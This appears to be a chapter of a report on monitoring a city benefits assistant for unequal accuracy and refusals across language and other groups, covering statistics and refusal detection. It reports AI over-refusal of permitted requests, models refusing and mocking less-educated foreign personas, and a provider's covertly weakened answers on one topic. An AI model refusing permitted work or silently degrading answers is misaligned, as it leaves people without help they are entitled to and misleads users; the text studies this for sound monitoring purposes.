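The assistant passes with a ratio of 0.90 when the rule is applied to the share of requests answered. It would still pass until Somali refusals exceeded 21.6%, almost eleven times the English rate. The rule works better in hiring because employers often reject a large share of applicants. When the best-served group succeeds nearly every time, the ratio of success rates changes little, even if another group fails several times as often.

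The agencies recognised this in their guidance, which gives the example of a rule against hiring people with an arrest record. The rule would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people, so the selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. They call four-fifths a rule of thumb and deny that it tolerates "up to 20% discrimination". A ratio below four-fifths does not always show adverse impact either. If an employer hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but four hires are too few to conclude anything.

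A ratio of failures can also mislead. Refusal rates of 0.1% and 0.6% differ sixfold, as do the rates in the example, but for 2,000 Somali requests that means 12 refusals instead of 2. At the rates in the example, Somali speakers get 240 refusals a month instead of the 40 they would get at the English rate. The city should report both rates, their difference and the 200 extra refusals, with the ratio as a supplement.

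The rule's legal standing in the US is now uncertain. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government on law, concluded that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend the Act or end private claims or claims under state law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and the EEOC said the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The legal uncertainty does not affect the rule's arithmetic, and the rule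 never covered a benefits assistant.

### When equal figures are the wrong aim

Several measures of equal treatment sound reasonable, but a system often can't satisfy them all. Take 1,000 pensioners and 1,000 students who ask an assistant whether they qualify for housing benefit. Suppose 60% of the pensioners and 20% of the students qualify. These shares are the groups' base rates. In both groups, the assistant wrongly tells 10% of those who qualify that they don't, and 10% of those who don't qualify that they do.

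| | Pensioners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Qualify, and the assistant says yes | 540 of 600 | 180 of 200 |
| Don't qualify, and the assistant says yes | 40 of 400 | 80 of 800 |
| Share of all who get a yes | 58% | 26% |
| Share of yes answers that are right | 93% | 69% |

The error rates are equal, yet a student who hears "you qualify" has much less reason to believe it. In general, with base rate b, a share t of qualifying people who get a yes, and a false positive rate f, the share of yes answers that are right is

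bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

If t and f are the same in two groups but b differs, this share must also differ, unless f is zero. The provider could make a yes equally reliable for students by cutting their false positive rate to about 1.7%, but the error rates would then be unequal. The share who get a yes also differs between the groups, with a ratio of 0.45, far below four-fifths. If the assistant made no errors, the ratio would fall to 20/60, or 0.33.

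The conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable answers shrinks as errors become rarer, and it disappears for a system that makes none. That helps the city, because the benefit rules usually determine a right answer that the provider can work towards. A model that predicts which patients will fall ill will always make some errors, so its users have to decide which measure matters more. For housing benefit, the false negative rate is a good choice, since a wrong "no" harms a resident most. Equal shares of "yes" answers across groups would be a bad target, because the assistant could reach it only by misinforming people.

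Other tasks call for different answers to different groups. *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes a test of whether models can recognise such cases, using 16,000 multiple-choice questions. One topic is whether a synagogue may turn down a Christian who applies to be its rabbi, as US law allows. Of the ten language models tested, two that scored almost perfectly on popular fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 on this one, meaning that they treated groups alike in about a quarter of the cases where they shouldn't. Telling a model to avoid bias made the results worse. The models are now old, but the finding also matters for writing tests. If the city's staff change an invented resident from a citizen to an asylum seeker, the right answer may change too, so they need to write down the correct answer for each version instead of counting every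 difference as a fault.

Critics oppose fixed targets for equal outcomes for different reasons. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to liability based on unequal results, which the Justice Department believes pressures employers to discriminate by race. Raman and colleagues argue that fairness depends on the setting, so a rule such as four-fifths can't suit a model with thousands of uses. They would instead require providers and deployers to collect and share information. The EEOC defended the four-fifths rule on practical grounds, because employers can apply it easily and statistical tests on small samples often fail to confirm even a large real difference.

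Both objections are weaker against monitoring than against a legal target. If the city compares refusal rates and finds that the assistant misreads Somali questions about rent arrears, fixing the fault takes nothing away from English speakers. A gap in the figures is a reason to investigate, and the city can decide what to do once it knows whether the cause is a fault or a real difference in circumstances.

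### When to reset a baseline

Some changes make an old baseline useless. If the council rewrites the benefit rules, residents ask new questions and the right answers change. If the city decides to count "please call us" as a refusal, the refusal rate jumps even though the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed. A lasting change in who uses the service can also make a baseline useless, as can a new version of the assistant that the city has tested and accepted. After any of these changes, the city should measure the new level and check that it is acceptable before adopting it as the new baseline.

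A group's baseline also needs to be reset after an improvement. If a repair raises accuracy in Somali from 68% to 88% and the baseline stays at 68%, the assistant could lose almost all of that gain before anyone was alerted.

Resetting the baseline on a schedule is riskier. Suppose Somali accuracy is 88% in January and falls by one point every month, and that the software raises an alarm when accuracy is more than two points below the baseline. If the baseline stays at January's figure, the software raises an alarm in April. If the baseline resets each month to the previous month's accuracy, the gap is always one point and the software never raises an alarm. By December accuracy is 77%, and correct answers have fallen from 1,760 a month to 1,540.

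Averaging over several months helps less than it might seem. When accuracy falls by d points a month and the baseline is the average of the previous k months, the gap is

d(k + 1)/2

With a one-point monthly fall and a three-month average, the gap is exactly two points, so the alarm still doesn't go off. A 12-month average gives a gap of 6.5 points, which would set off the alarm, but it takes longer to adjust after a change that the city intended.

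The simplest protection is to keep two baselines for each group. A recent baseline is used to detect sudden changes, and the original one, or the level the city last deliberately accepted, is used to detect slow ones. Each reset needs a written reason, the old and new values, and the name of the person who approved it, preferably not the manager whose results look better afterwards. Repeated alarms are not a good enough reason for a reset, because they may have occurred because Somali speakers were getting worse answers every month.

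## Estimating rates for small and overlapping groups

A simple random review doesn't give the city a usable estimate of accuracy on Somali requests to compare with a baseline. If caseworkers check 400 of the month's 100,000 requests at random, about 360 will be in English, 32 in Spanish and 8 in Somali. With 8 cases and a true accuracy of 88%, the margin of error is more than 22 percentage points. About one month in ten, the sample would contain four or fewer Somali cases.

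Noisy estimates also make small groups look like the best or the worst. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, reanalysed death rates for 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper named the trusts with the highest and lowest rates. Rates varied more among small trusts than among large ones, as expected from chance. If the city ranked its groups by accuracy, the smallest would tend to land at the top or bottom for the same reason.

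### Reviewing a set number from each group

The usual remedy is a stratified review, in which staff draw a separate random sample from each group. With 400 cases from each language, the margin at 88% accuracy is

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 400) = 3.2 percentage points

This triples the work to 1,200 cases. If the city can review only 400, it could take about 133 from each language. The Somali margin would then be about 5.5 points, while the English margin, at 92% accuracy, would grow from 2.8 points to 4.6. That seems worthwhile, because the city knows far less about the Somali answers.

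The overall figure then needs reweighting. For instance, after the update that damaged the Somali answers, a plain average of the three languages' accuracies is 83.5%, but weighting each language by its share of requests gives the correct 91.81%.

The sample within each language still has to be random. Filling the Somali quota from complaints would bias the estimate, even though it would be quick. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) used conversations in which people had rated every response, and sampled rejected responses about twice as often as the rest. A larger sample did not remove the resulting bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

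Reading whole conversations might also save caseworkers time, but they learn less from several answers to one resident than from the same number of answers to different residents. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the standard correction. If a sample of n cases includes B cases from each person, it is equivalent to n / (1 + ρ(B − 1)) independent cases, where ρ measures how alike one person's cases are, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.1, 400 answers, four to each of 100 residents, are equivalent to about 308 independent answers.

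By contrast, the margin of error shrinks when the review covers a large part of the group. The 400 Somali cases reviewed are a fifth of the month's 2,000, which cuts the margin from 3.2 points to about 2.8. This correction applies only if the city wants to know how many of that month's answers were wrong. If it wants to know whether the assistant has become less reliable, the 2,000 requests are only a sample of what people might have asked, and the margin stays at 3.2.

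### How many cases it takes to detect a fall

A margin of 3 points sounds good enough to catch a 5-point fall, but a comparison of two months contains the sampling error of both. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for the number of cases in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

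Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies before and after. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real fall of this size, at 80%. For a fall from 88% to 83%, the formula gives

7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.1411) / 0.0025 ≈ 774

Some calculators use a slightly different formula, which appears in *Statistical primer* and gives about 778. With only 400 cases a month, the city would detect the fall about half the time.

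According to Naqvi and colleagues, the convention of 80% power treats a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect, a weighting a benefits office might well disagree with. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and requires about 1,036 cases, more than half of all Somali requests in a month.

Larger failures take far fewer cases to detect. The formula gives 64 cases a month for the fall from 88% to 68%. The city could therefore review about 100 Somali answers every month to catch a serious failure quickly, and combine several months of answers to look for a small one.

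These counts refer to the cases in the denominator of the rate. For a false negative rate, the denominator includes only families who qualify. In Anglin's example, estimating a false negative rate to within 5 percentage points takes 99 positive cases. If only a quarter of the texts are positive, staff have to label 396 texts to get them.

### The Wilson interval

Suppose the city has reviewed just 30 Somali answers and found 21 correct, or 70%. The usual interval runs from 54% to 86%, but its formula works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. If all 8 answers in a sample were correct, the formula would give a margin of zero, even though 8 cases are too few to show that the assistant is always correct.

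The Wilson interval avoids this. For each possible true rate, it asks whether the observed result would be unusually far away, and it keeps the rates for which the answer is no. With z = 1.96, the limits are

[x + z²/2 ± z√(np(1 − p) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

where x is the number correct, n the number reviewed and p = x/n. For 21 out of 30, this is (22.92 ± 5.28) / 33.84, or about 52% to 83%. The centre is 68% instead of 70%, because the formula in effect adds about four invented cases, half of them correct. For 8 out of 8, the interval runs from 68% to 100%.

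Anglin compared the methods by simulation. With fewer than 50 cases and a high true rate, the usual 95% interval often contained that rate less than 90% of the time, and in some settings 60% of the time or less. The Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends against the usual interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

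The Wilson interval for the accuracy of the Somali answers runs from 52% to 83%. All of it lies below the 88% baseline, so the answers have probably become worse, but the interval is too wide for the city to tell whether the decline is modest or disastrous.

### Pulling an estimate towards a reference value

Partial pooling gives a steadier estimate by combining a small group's results with a reference value, p₀:

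(x + m·p₀) / (n + m)

The reference value p₀ counts as much as m reviewed cases. With p₀ = 88% and m = 50, the estimate for a group with 21 correct answers out of 30 is (21 + 44) / 80, or 81%. The group's own data have a weight of 30/80, which rises as staff review more of its cases.

The choice of m implies an assumption about how much groups differ. In the standard model that Kawano and colleagues use, a group's own data get the weight σ² / (σ² + d), where d is the sampling variance of the group's estimate and σ is how far a group's true rate typically is from the reference value. At 88% accuracy, m = 50 corresponds to a σ of about 4.6 points. A city that chooses m = 50 therefore assumes that a 20-point failure almost never happens, and its estimates will understate such a failure if it occurs.

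The cost shows up when 30 cases come from groups with different true accuracies:

| True accuracy | Typical error without pooling | Average pooled estimate | Typical error with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 5.9 points | 88.0% | 2.2 points |
| 83% | 6.9 points | 86.1% | 4.0 points |
| 68% | 8.5 points | 80.5% | 12.9 points |

Pooling helps if accuracy is still close to the reference value, but it makes a 20-point fall look like a 7.5-point fall. In this example, it does more harm than good once the true accuracy is about 11 points below the reference. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) derives the same trade-off in general terms. Pooling is most useful when the group's own estimate is noisy and its true value is near the reference, and most harmful when the estimate is already precise or the reference is badly chosen.

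The source of the reference value therefore matters. Kawano and colleagues estimated one language model's accuracy on 34 types of task after grading about a tenth of 9,324 questions. Pulling every estimate towards a common average barely helped. The typical error fell from 8.2 points to 5.9 when they also used the past difficulty of the questions and how the task types were related. On the rated conversations, they added an AI judge's scores and details of each conversation. In the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates, this cut the average width of the intervals from 15 points to 7 on a 100-point satisfaction scale. The city could also try an automatic judge, though one that reads Somali poorly would help least with Somali conversations, where the city needs it most.

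For alarms, the city would do better to use the unpooled count and its Wilson interval, since pooling towards the old baseline hides the change staff are looking for. Pooled estimates suit tasks such as planning how many Somali-speaking caseworkers to hire, where large monthly swings in the estimate do more harm than a slight bias.

### Groups that overlap

The assistant may fail Somali-speaking residents over 65 even if it serves most Somali speakers and most older people well. But each added trait multiplies the number of combinations and leaves fewer requests in each. Adding four age bands would turn the 36 cells formed by language, kind of question and device into 144. Somali requests would be spread across 48 of those cells, with an average of about 42 a month in each, and a sample would include only some of them.

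The problem appears even in large datasets. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 5,000 diabetes patients, including 2,689 women. Of the women, 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Splitting the patients by sex, age and ethnicity gave 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 people. Analysts often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which can hide the people most at risk.

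Herlihy and colleagues instead estimate each combination from its parts. Applied to the assistant, their model would start from average accuracy and add one adjustment for speaking Somali and another for being over 65. It would also include an adjustment for the combination, but a penalty keeps this at or near zero unless the data clearly support it. Suppose average accuracy is 92%, speaking Somali lowers it by 4 points, and being over 65 lowers it by 3. The starting estimate for Somali speakers over 65 is then 85%, and results much worse than that would justify the extra adjustment.

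On the diabetes data, this method gave much more accurate estimates than treating each group separately, especially for small groups. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. An earlier pooling method, from *Model-based metrics* (2021), produced even narrower intervals, but in Herlihy and colleagues' test they missed the true value too often. *Model-based metrics* itself says there is "no substitute for better data".

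Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference between groups in the share of high-risk patients the model missed. Because the intervals were so wide, they considered the samples too small to settle the question and warned against reading the result as proof of equal performance. Likewise, a city that finds "no significant difference" for 15 older Somali speakers has learned very little about whether its system works equally well for them.

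### Searching for a subgroup with SHIFT

These methods need staff to name the groups. Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, searches for a subgroup whose accuracy has dropped, using data from two periods or places. It works in five steps:

1. Experts set the minimum drop and the minimum subgroup size, which in one case study were 5 percentage points and 5% of the people.
2. The software splits the data from both periods into a part for searching and a part for testing.
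3. On the search part, it fits models that predict the chance of an error for each case, before and after. To look for a change in outcomes, it puts a case in the candidate subgroup if the predicted chance has risen by more than the chosen limit.
4. On the test part, it checks whether errors in that subgroup really rose by more than the limit, with a correction for mistakes in the fitted models.
5. If they did, it tests which input variables could account for the drop.

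SHIFT runs steps 3 and 4 separately for two possible causes. In an outcome shift, the correct answers change for the same inputs, as when the council changes how it counts pension income. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, perhaps because more older residents now ask about complicated pensions. SHIFT measures the effect of a covariate shift by holding the old error rate for each kind of case fixed and changing only the mix of cases within the subgroup. It assumes that the model is the same in both periods, so after a provider's update the city couldn't accept these explanations without further checks.

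In step 5, SHIFT tests the claim that a change in one variable, or a small set of them, explains the drop, and it flags the variables for which it cannot reject that claim. With little data it can reject few claims, so it may flag several variables that do not explain the drop, and someone still has to investigate the flagged variables.

Singh and colleagues first tried SHIFT on simulated data. In one simulation, outcomes changed for only 7.8% of cases and overall accuracy fell by 0.5 points. SHIFT detected the problem in 56% of trials, compared with 26% and 6% for two existing tests. In another simulation, where the inputs changed, SHIFT detected the problem in 94% of trials, compared with 46% for the better existing test.

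They then applied one hospital's model for predicting readmissions at another hospital that serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, and the team found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected this, the drop due to changed inputs was no longer statistically significant.

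In the other case, a model trained to predict public health insurance in Nebraska lost 13.7 points of accuracy in Louisiana, and 19.4 points in a subgroup of about half the people. Correcting the model only for that subgroup gave an AUC of 74.8% overall, compared with 73.0% for retraining it for everyone. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage may be due to chance.

Both real subgroups were large, so these results are less relevant to a group as small as the Somali speakers. Singh and colleagues recommend at least 100 cases in the smallest subgroup of interest. A random review would need about 5,000 cases to include 100 in Somali, so the city should run the search within a stratified Somali sample.

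### Confirming a subgroup on fresh data

When a search picks out the subgroup with the worst results, some of the poor performance is usually due to chance. Suppose the assistant is 88% accurate in all 36 subgroups and staff review 30 cases from each. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 74%, but a new sample from the same subgroup would average about 88%.

How strong this evidence is therefore depends on how staff came to look at it. If they had chosen one cell in advance, the chance of seeing 21 or fewer correct answers out of 30 would be 0.7% at a true accuracy of 88%. If they had checked 36 cells with that same true accuracy, the chance that at least one would score that low would be about 22%.

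Statisticians call this the winner's curse. As *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains for medical trials, the estimate for a subgroup found by search is biased towards the extreme, and an ordinary confidence interval contains the true value too rarely. Splitting the data, as SHIFT does, removes this bias. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that splitting also leaves fewer cases for finding the subgroup and for estimating its rate, which widens the interval. Swapping the two parts, repeating the analysis and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision.

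The city has logged far more requests than it has reviewed, so it can check a suspected problem in days instead of a month. If 21 of 30 answers to older Somali speakers were correct, caseworkers can draw another 60 unreviewed requests from the same group and month, and use those 60 alone to judge whether there is a problem. This wouldn't show whether the problem lasts, so staff should also check the next month's requests, using a method that accounts for repeated testing.

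A difference found in a group named in advance still needs confirmation. According to *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights*, when a heart-failure trial finds no overall effect, later trials typically fail to reproduce its differences between subgroups, even those the researchers specified beforehand. While the city waits for confirmation, it can send older Somali speakers to a caseworker if a wrong answer could lead to them losing their home.

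## Counting refusals and comparing them between groups

The city can count refusals across far more requests than it can check for accuracy, because anyone who reads the language can usually recognise a refusal, while judging whether an answer about housing benefit is correct takes a caseworker who knows the rules. The count can still be badly wrong, because some refusals don't look like refusals and others never appear in the model's log.

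### Kinds of refusal

Suppose a resident asks the assistant whether a new job will end their housing benefit. The system could withhold a proper answer in five ways:

| Kind | What the resident gets | What the city needs to record |
|---|---|---|
| Outright | An apology and a statement that the assistant can't help | The answer |
| Partial | The general income limit, but nothing about the resident's own wages | The answer, and which parts of the question it covers |
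| Evasive | Tips on starting a new job, with nothing about benefit | The question and the answer together |
| Blocked by a separate filter | A standard notice, or no reply | The filter's decision |
| Downgraded | An answer from a weaker model, or a deliberately weakened answer | Which model replied, and under what restrictions |

A downgraded answer is a borderline case, since the resident does get a reply. It is still worth counting because a restriction kept the resident from getting help the system could have given, sometimes without the resident knowing.

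The separate filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into categories. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, has several. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when one of them detects a restricted biology topic, the system sends the request to a less capable model, and the user can see the switch. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

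Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that users couldn't see. It covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the relevant passage from the original system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic would make Fable's own answers to these requests less effective rather than pass the requests to another model. Its methods would include changing the prompt and using "steering vectors", which alter the model's internal activity as it writes.

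Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within hours of the release, researchers and developers were protesting about the paragraph, which they had found in a 319-page document. By the next day the company had decided to make the restriction visible, and it apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". The restriction remained, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, as revised on 11 June, describes a filter that passes such requests to an Opus model, as Fable's other fallbacks do. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

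Counting refusals would not have revealed the hidden version, because users would have received answers that looked ordinary but were worse than they could have been. The critics learned of it from the documentation. The 0.03% figure is an average over everyone who uses the model, so the restriction could still have affected a large share of the questions from someone who builds training systems for a living. Deployers can regularly run a fixed set of test questions and watch for a drop in quality, but they depend mostly on the provider to disclose restrictions like this one.

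### What to count and what to divide by

Staff need a written rule for borderline outputs before they start counting refusals. A clarifying question such as "Do you live alone?" isn't a refusal if an answer follows. A reply such as "Please call us" counts as a refusal if the assistant should have been able to answer. Timeouts and blank replies caused by technical faults also leave people without help, but they need a different fix, so it makes sense to count them separately.

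The denominator should include every request residents send. Suppose they send 1,000 requests in Somali, a filter blocks 60, and the model refuses 30 of the 940 that reach it. The model's log gives a refusal rate of 3.2% (30/940), but residents have 9% of their requests refused (90/1,000). If the filter is a separate product with its own log, the city could easily miss two-thirds of the refusals.

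Counting people can give a different result from counting requests. Suppose 100 residents use the assistant and 90 get an answer at the first attempt. The other 10 each rephrase their question twice and get three refusals. That makes 30 refusals in 120 requests, or 25%, although only 10% of residents went without an answer. If 10 of 100 residents in another group are refused once and give up, the rate is 10% by either method. The two groups then have very different refusal rates by request, even though the same share of people in each got no help. However, counting by person doesn't show the extra attempts made by someone who gets an answer only at the third try. The city should keep both figures. It should also include refused requests in its accuracy figures, since leaving them out can make a system look more accurate than it is.

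### How software detects refusals

The simplest method is phrase matching, where software searches each output for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It is fast, and anyone can inspect the list of phrases. But it may count a helpful answer as a refusal, such as a reply to someone facing eviction that begins "I'm sorry to hear that", and it misses the many refusals that contain no stock phrase.

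Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, showed how much difference the method of identifying refusals can make. They sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, and labelled the responses using both a phrase list and a model judge, which is a language model instructed to decide whether a response is a refusal. The judge was GPT-4o. For example, if an invented user asked how to cheat in a test and GPT-3.5 advised studying hard instead, the judge would count the response as a refusal but the phrase list would not.

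The two methods ranked age groups differently. GPT-3.5 refused users aged 13 to 17 least often by the phrase list, but by the judge's count it refused the oldest users least often when they asked for dangerous or illegal information. The model tended to change the subject gently with teenagers, which the phrase list could not detect. Users who introduced themselves got fewer stock-phrase refusals than users who went straight to their request, but not fewer refusals overall.

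A trained classifier falls between these methods in cost. Staff label a few thousand outputs as refusals or proper answers, and the classifier learns to tell them apart and can detect some gentler refusals. A model judge needs fewer labelled examples and can also read the question, which helps with evasive replies, but it costs more to run.

Teams can combine phrase matching with classification by a language model. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, used stock phrases to identify about 72% of responses as clear refusals, then had a language model sort the rest into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Two graduate students labelled 500 responses, and against their labels the method had an average F1 score of about 92%, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false ones. That is good overall, but the study compared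 41 groups, and 500 responses spread evenly would give only about 12 for each, too few to show whether the method makes more mistakes for some groups than for others.

With several languages, unequal mistakes are likely. An English phrase list finds almost nothing in Somali, and classifiers and judges tend to do worse in languages for which they had little training data. Let r be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the detector catches, and f the share of proper answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

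m = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose the true rates are 2% in English and 12% in Somali. The detector catches 95% of English refusals but only 60% of Somali ones, and it wrongly flags 1% of proper answers in both languages. The measured rates are 2.9% and 8.1%, so the gap appears to be about 5 points when it is really 10. If the city knows s and f, it can recover the true rate:

r = (m − f) / (s − f)

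For Somali this gives (8.1 − 1) / (60 − 1), or 12%. To find s and f, bilingual staff have to read a random sample of outputs, including those the detector did not flag. But 400 random Somali outputs would contain only about 48 refusals, so the estimate of s would have a margin of error of about 14 points, and the corrected rate could be from about 10% to 16%. With 2,000 Somali requests a month, the city may do better to skip the detector for that language and estimate the refusal rate directly from the outputs staff read.

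### Over-refusal and failure to refuse

Some refusals are correct. The assistant should not give out another resident's address or help someone forge a payslip. Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that the system's own rules allow, and the opposite fault is to fulfil a request that the rules prohibit. A single refusal rate mixes the two. Suppose 1,000 requests include 50 that the rules prohibit, and the provider then updates the assistant:

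| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of the 950 allowed requests | 19 (2%) | 38 (4%) |
| Refusals of the 50 prohibited requests | 45 (90%) | 26 (52%) |
| All refusals | 64 (6.4%) | 64 (6.4%) |

After the update, the assistant refuses twice as many people with ordinary questions and fulfils 24 prohibited requests instead of 5, but the total number of refusals doesn't change. The total can also differ between two groups that the assistant treats identically, if one group sends more prohibited requests.

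The two faults are best measured in different ways. If the assistant refuses 240 Somali requests in a month, one Somali-speaking caseworker can read them all and mark the ones it should have answered. Finding prohibited requests that it fulfilled would mean searching the other 1,760 for a handful of cases. It is easier to write a set of prohibited requests and test the assistant on them in every language that residents use. Khorramrouz and Levy cite earlier work which found that models refuse unsafe requests more accurately in some languages than in others.

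XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024) were two early tests of over-refusal. Both use harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Because the questions are public and fixed, a good score may partly reflect training on similar ones. Developers now report results from their own tests, with separate sets of harmful and benign requests, and Anthropic's system cards from 2026 show that the two results can change independently. On cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled single harmful requests well and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, so reducing one fault doesn't always increase the other. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and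 Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

These are a developer's tests of its own products, and they may cover only part of what users encounter. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has additional filters. In June, Anthropic reported "very low" over-refusal for both on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. That result described the model's answers in those areas, and did not reflect a filter in front of the model that was blocking almost every biology question Fable users asked at the time. The September result for Mythos 5.1 likewise leaves out Fable 5.1's filters, which Anthropic says still block some benign uses.

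Anthropic deliberately made the biology filter broad because it judged that helping someone to make a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and it accepted that many harmless questions would trigger fallbacks. It retrained the filter in August, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly go through, while virology and molecular design still trigger the fallback. The filter still has a safety margin, in which it blocks requests that are very probably harmless. The 85% figure doesn't show what share of the remaining fallbacks affect harmless requests. For a monitoring team, requests in the safety margin are over-refusals if the rules would allow them, even when the provider blocks them on purpose.

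### When refusals depend on who is asking

An assistant may refuse a request from one person and fulfil the same request for another. Researchers usually test for this by placing an invented user's biography, or persona, before a fixed question.

Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write sets of five biographies for identities defined by politics, age, gender, ethnicity or the American football team a person supports. They tried sensitive requests on 22 personas and kept the requests that the model refused for some personas but not all. GPT-3.5 refused 76% of requests for conservative arguments from liberal personas and 44% from conservative ones. For liberal arguments, it refused 40% of requests from liberal personas and 68% from conservative ones. Political views made no significant difference when the requests were for dangerous or illegal information, but the model refused women more often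 than men and Asian-American personas more often than other ethnic groups. It also refused Los Angeles Chargers fans 5 to 10 percentage points more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans, depending on the kind of request.

These rates are much higher than ordinary users would have met, because the requests were chosen to be borderline. For dangerous information, two sets of biographies describing the same ethnic group could get significantly different results, so some of the gaps between groups may reflect details of the five biographies. A lower refusal rate for such information isn't clearly better treatment, since a model should withhold some of it.

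By contrast, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, used questions that a model had little reason to refuse. They took 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, put a short biography before each, and counted a refusal whenever the model chose none of the answers. The percentages refused were:

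| Invented user | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

A foreign background or little education alone made little difference to Claude 3 Opus's refusal rate, but the two together tripled it. The model refused to tell a less educated Russian user what kind of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, but answered "nuclear" when given no biography. The team also read the refusals and found a difference in tone that counting them would not detect. About 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language, compared with under 1% for more educated users.

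The biographies were crude. The less educated foreign user wrote in broken English about fishing and old cars, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such caricatures may exaggerate the effect. All the questions were in English, so the study doesn't show how models respond to questions in other languages, such as Somali.

The same problem can arise with images. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal as Silence*, asked GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts pictures, to classify people in images as male or female. They used the same image and task each time and changed only the gender identity in the prompt. The model refused significantly more often for transgender and non-binary personas than for others. The task was itself about gender, so the result may not apply to questions about other subjects, such as rent.

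*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, covering 15 personas and 16 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The personas were defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, rate a text's politeness, or rate its offensiveness, and the instructions came in nine wordings. Testing every combination would have been too expensive, so the team randomly sampled personas and wordings for each text, giving 127,010 prompts per model. They detected refusals by phrase matching.

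Averaged over all models and personas, the refusal rate was 1.4% for the logic task, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. Without two Llama 2 models, the offensiveness rate would be about 5%. On the two sensitive tasks, the average rate was highest for Black personas (14.7%) and white ones (12.3%), followed by transgender women, Muslims and transgender men at a little over 8% each. Since the rate was high for white personas too, the mention of race itself may have triggered many of the refusals. The prompts assigned the persona to the model instead of describing the user, and some models refused because they would not adopt it. The study is therefore weaker evidence about how models treat real people who mention their race or religion.

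### When refusals depend on whom the text is about

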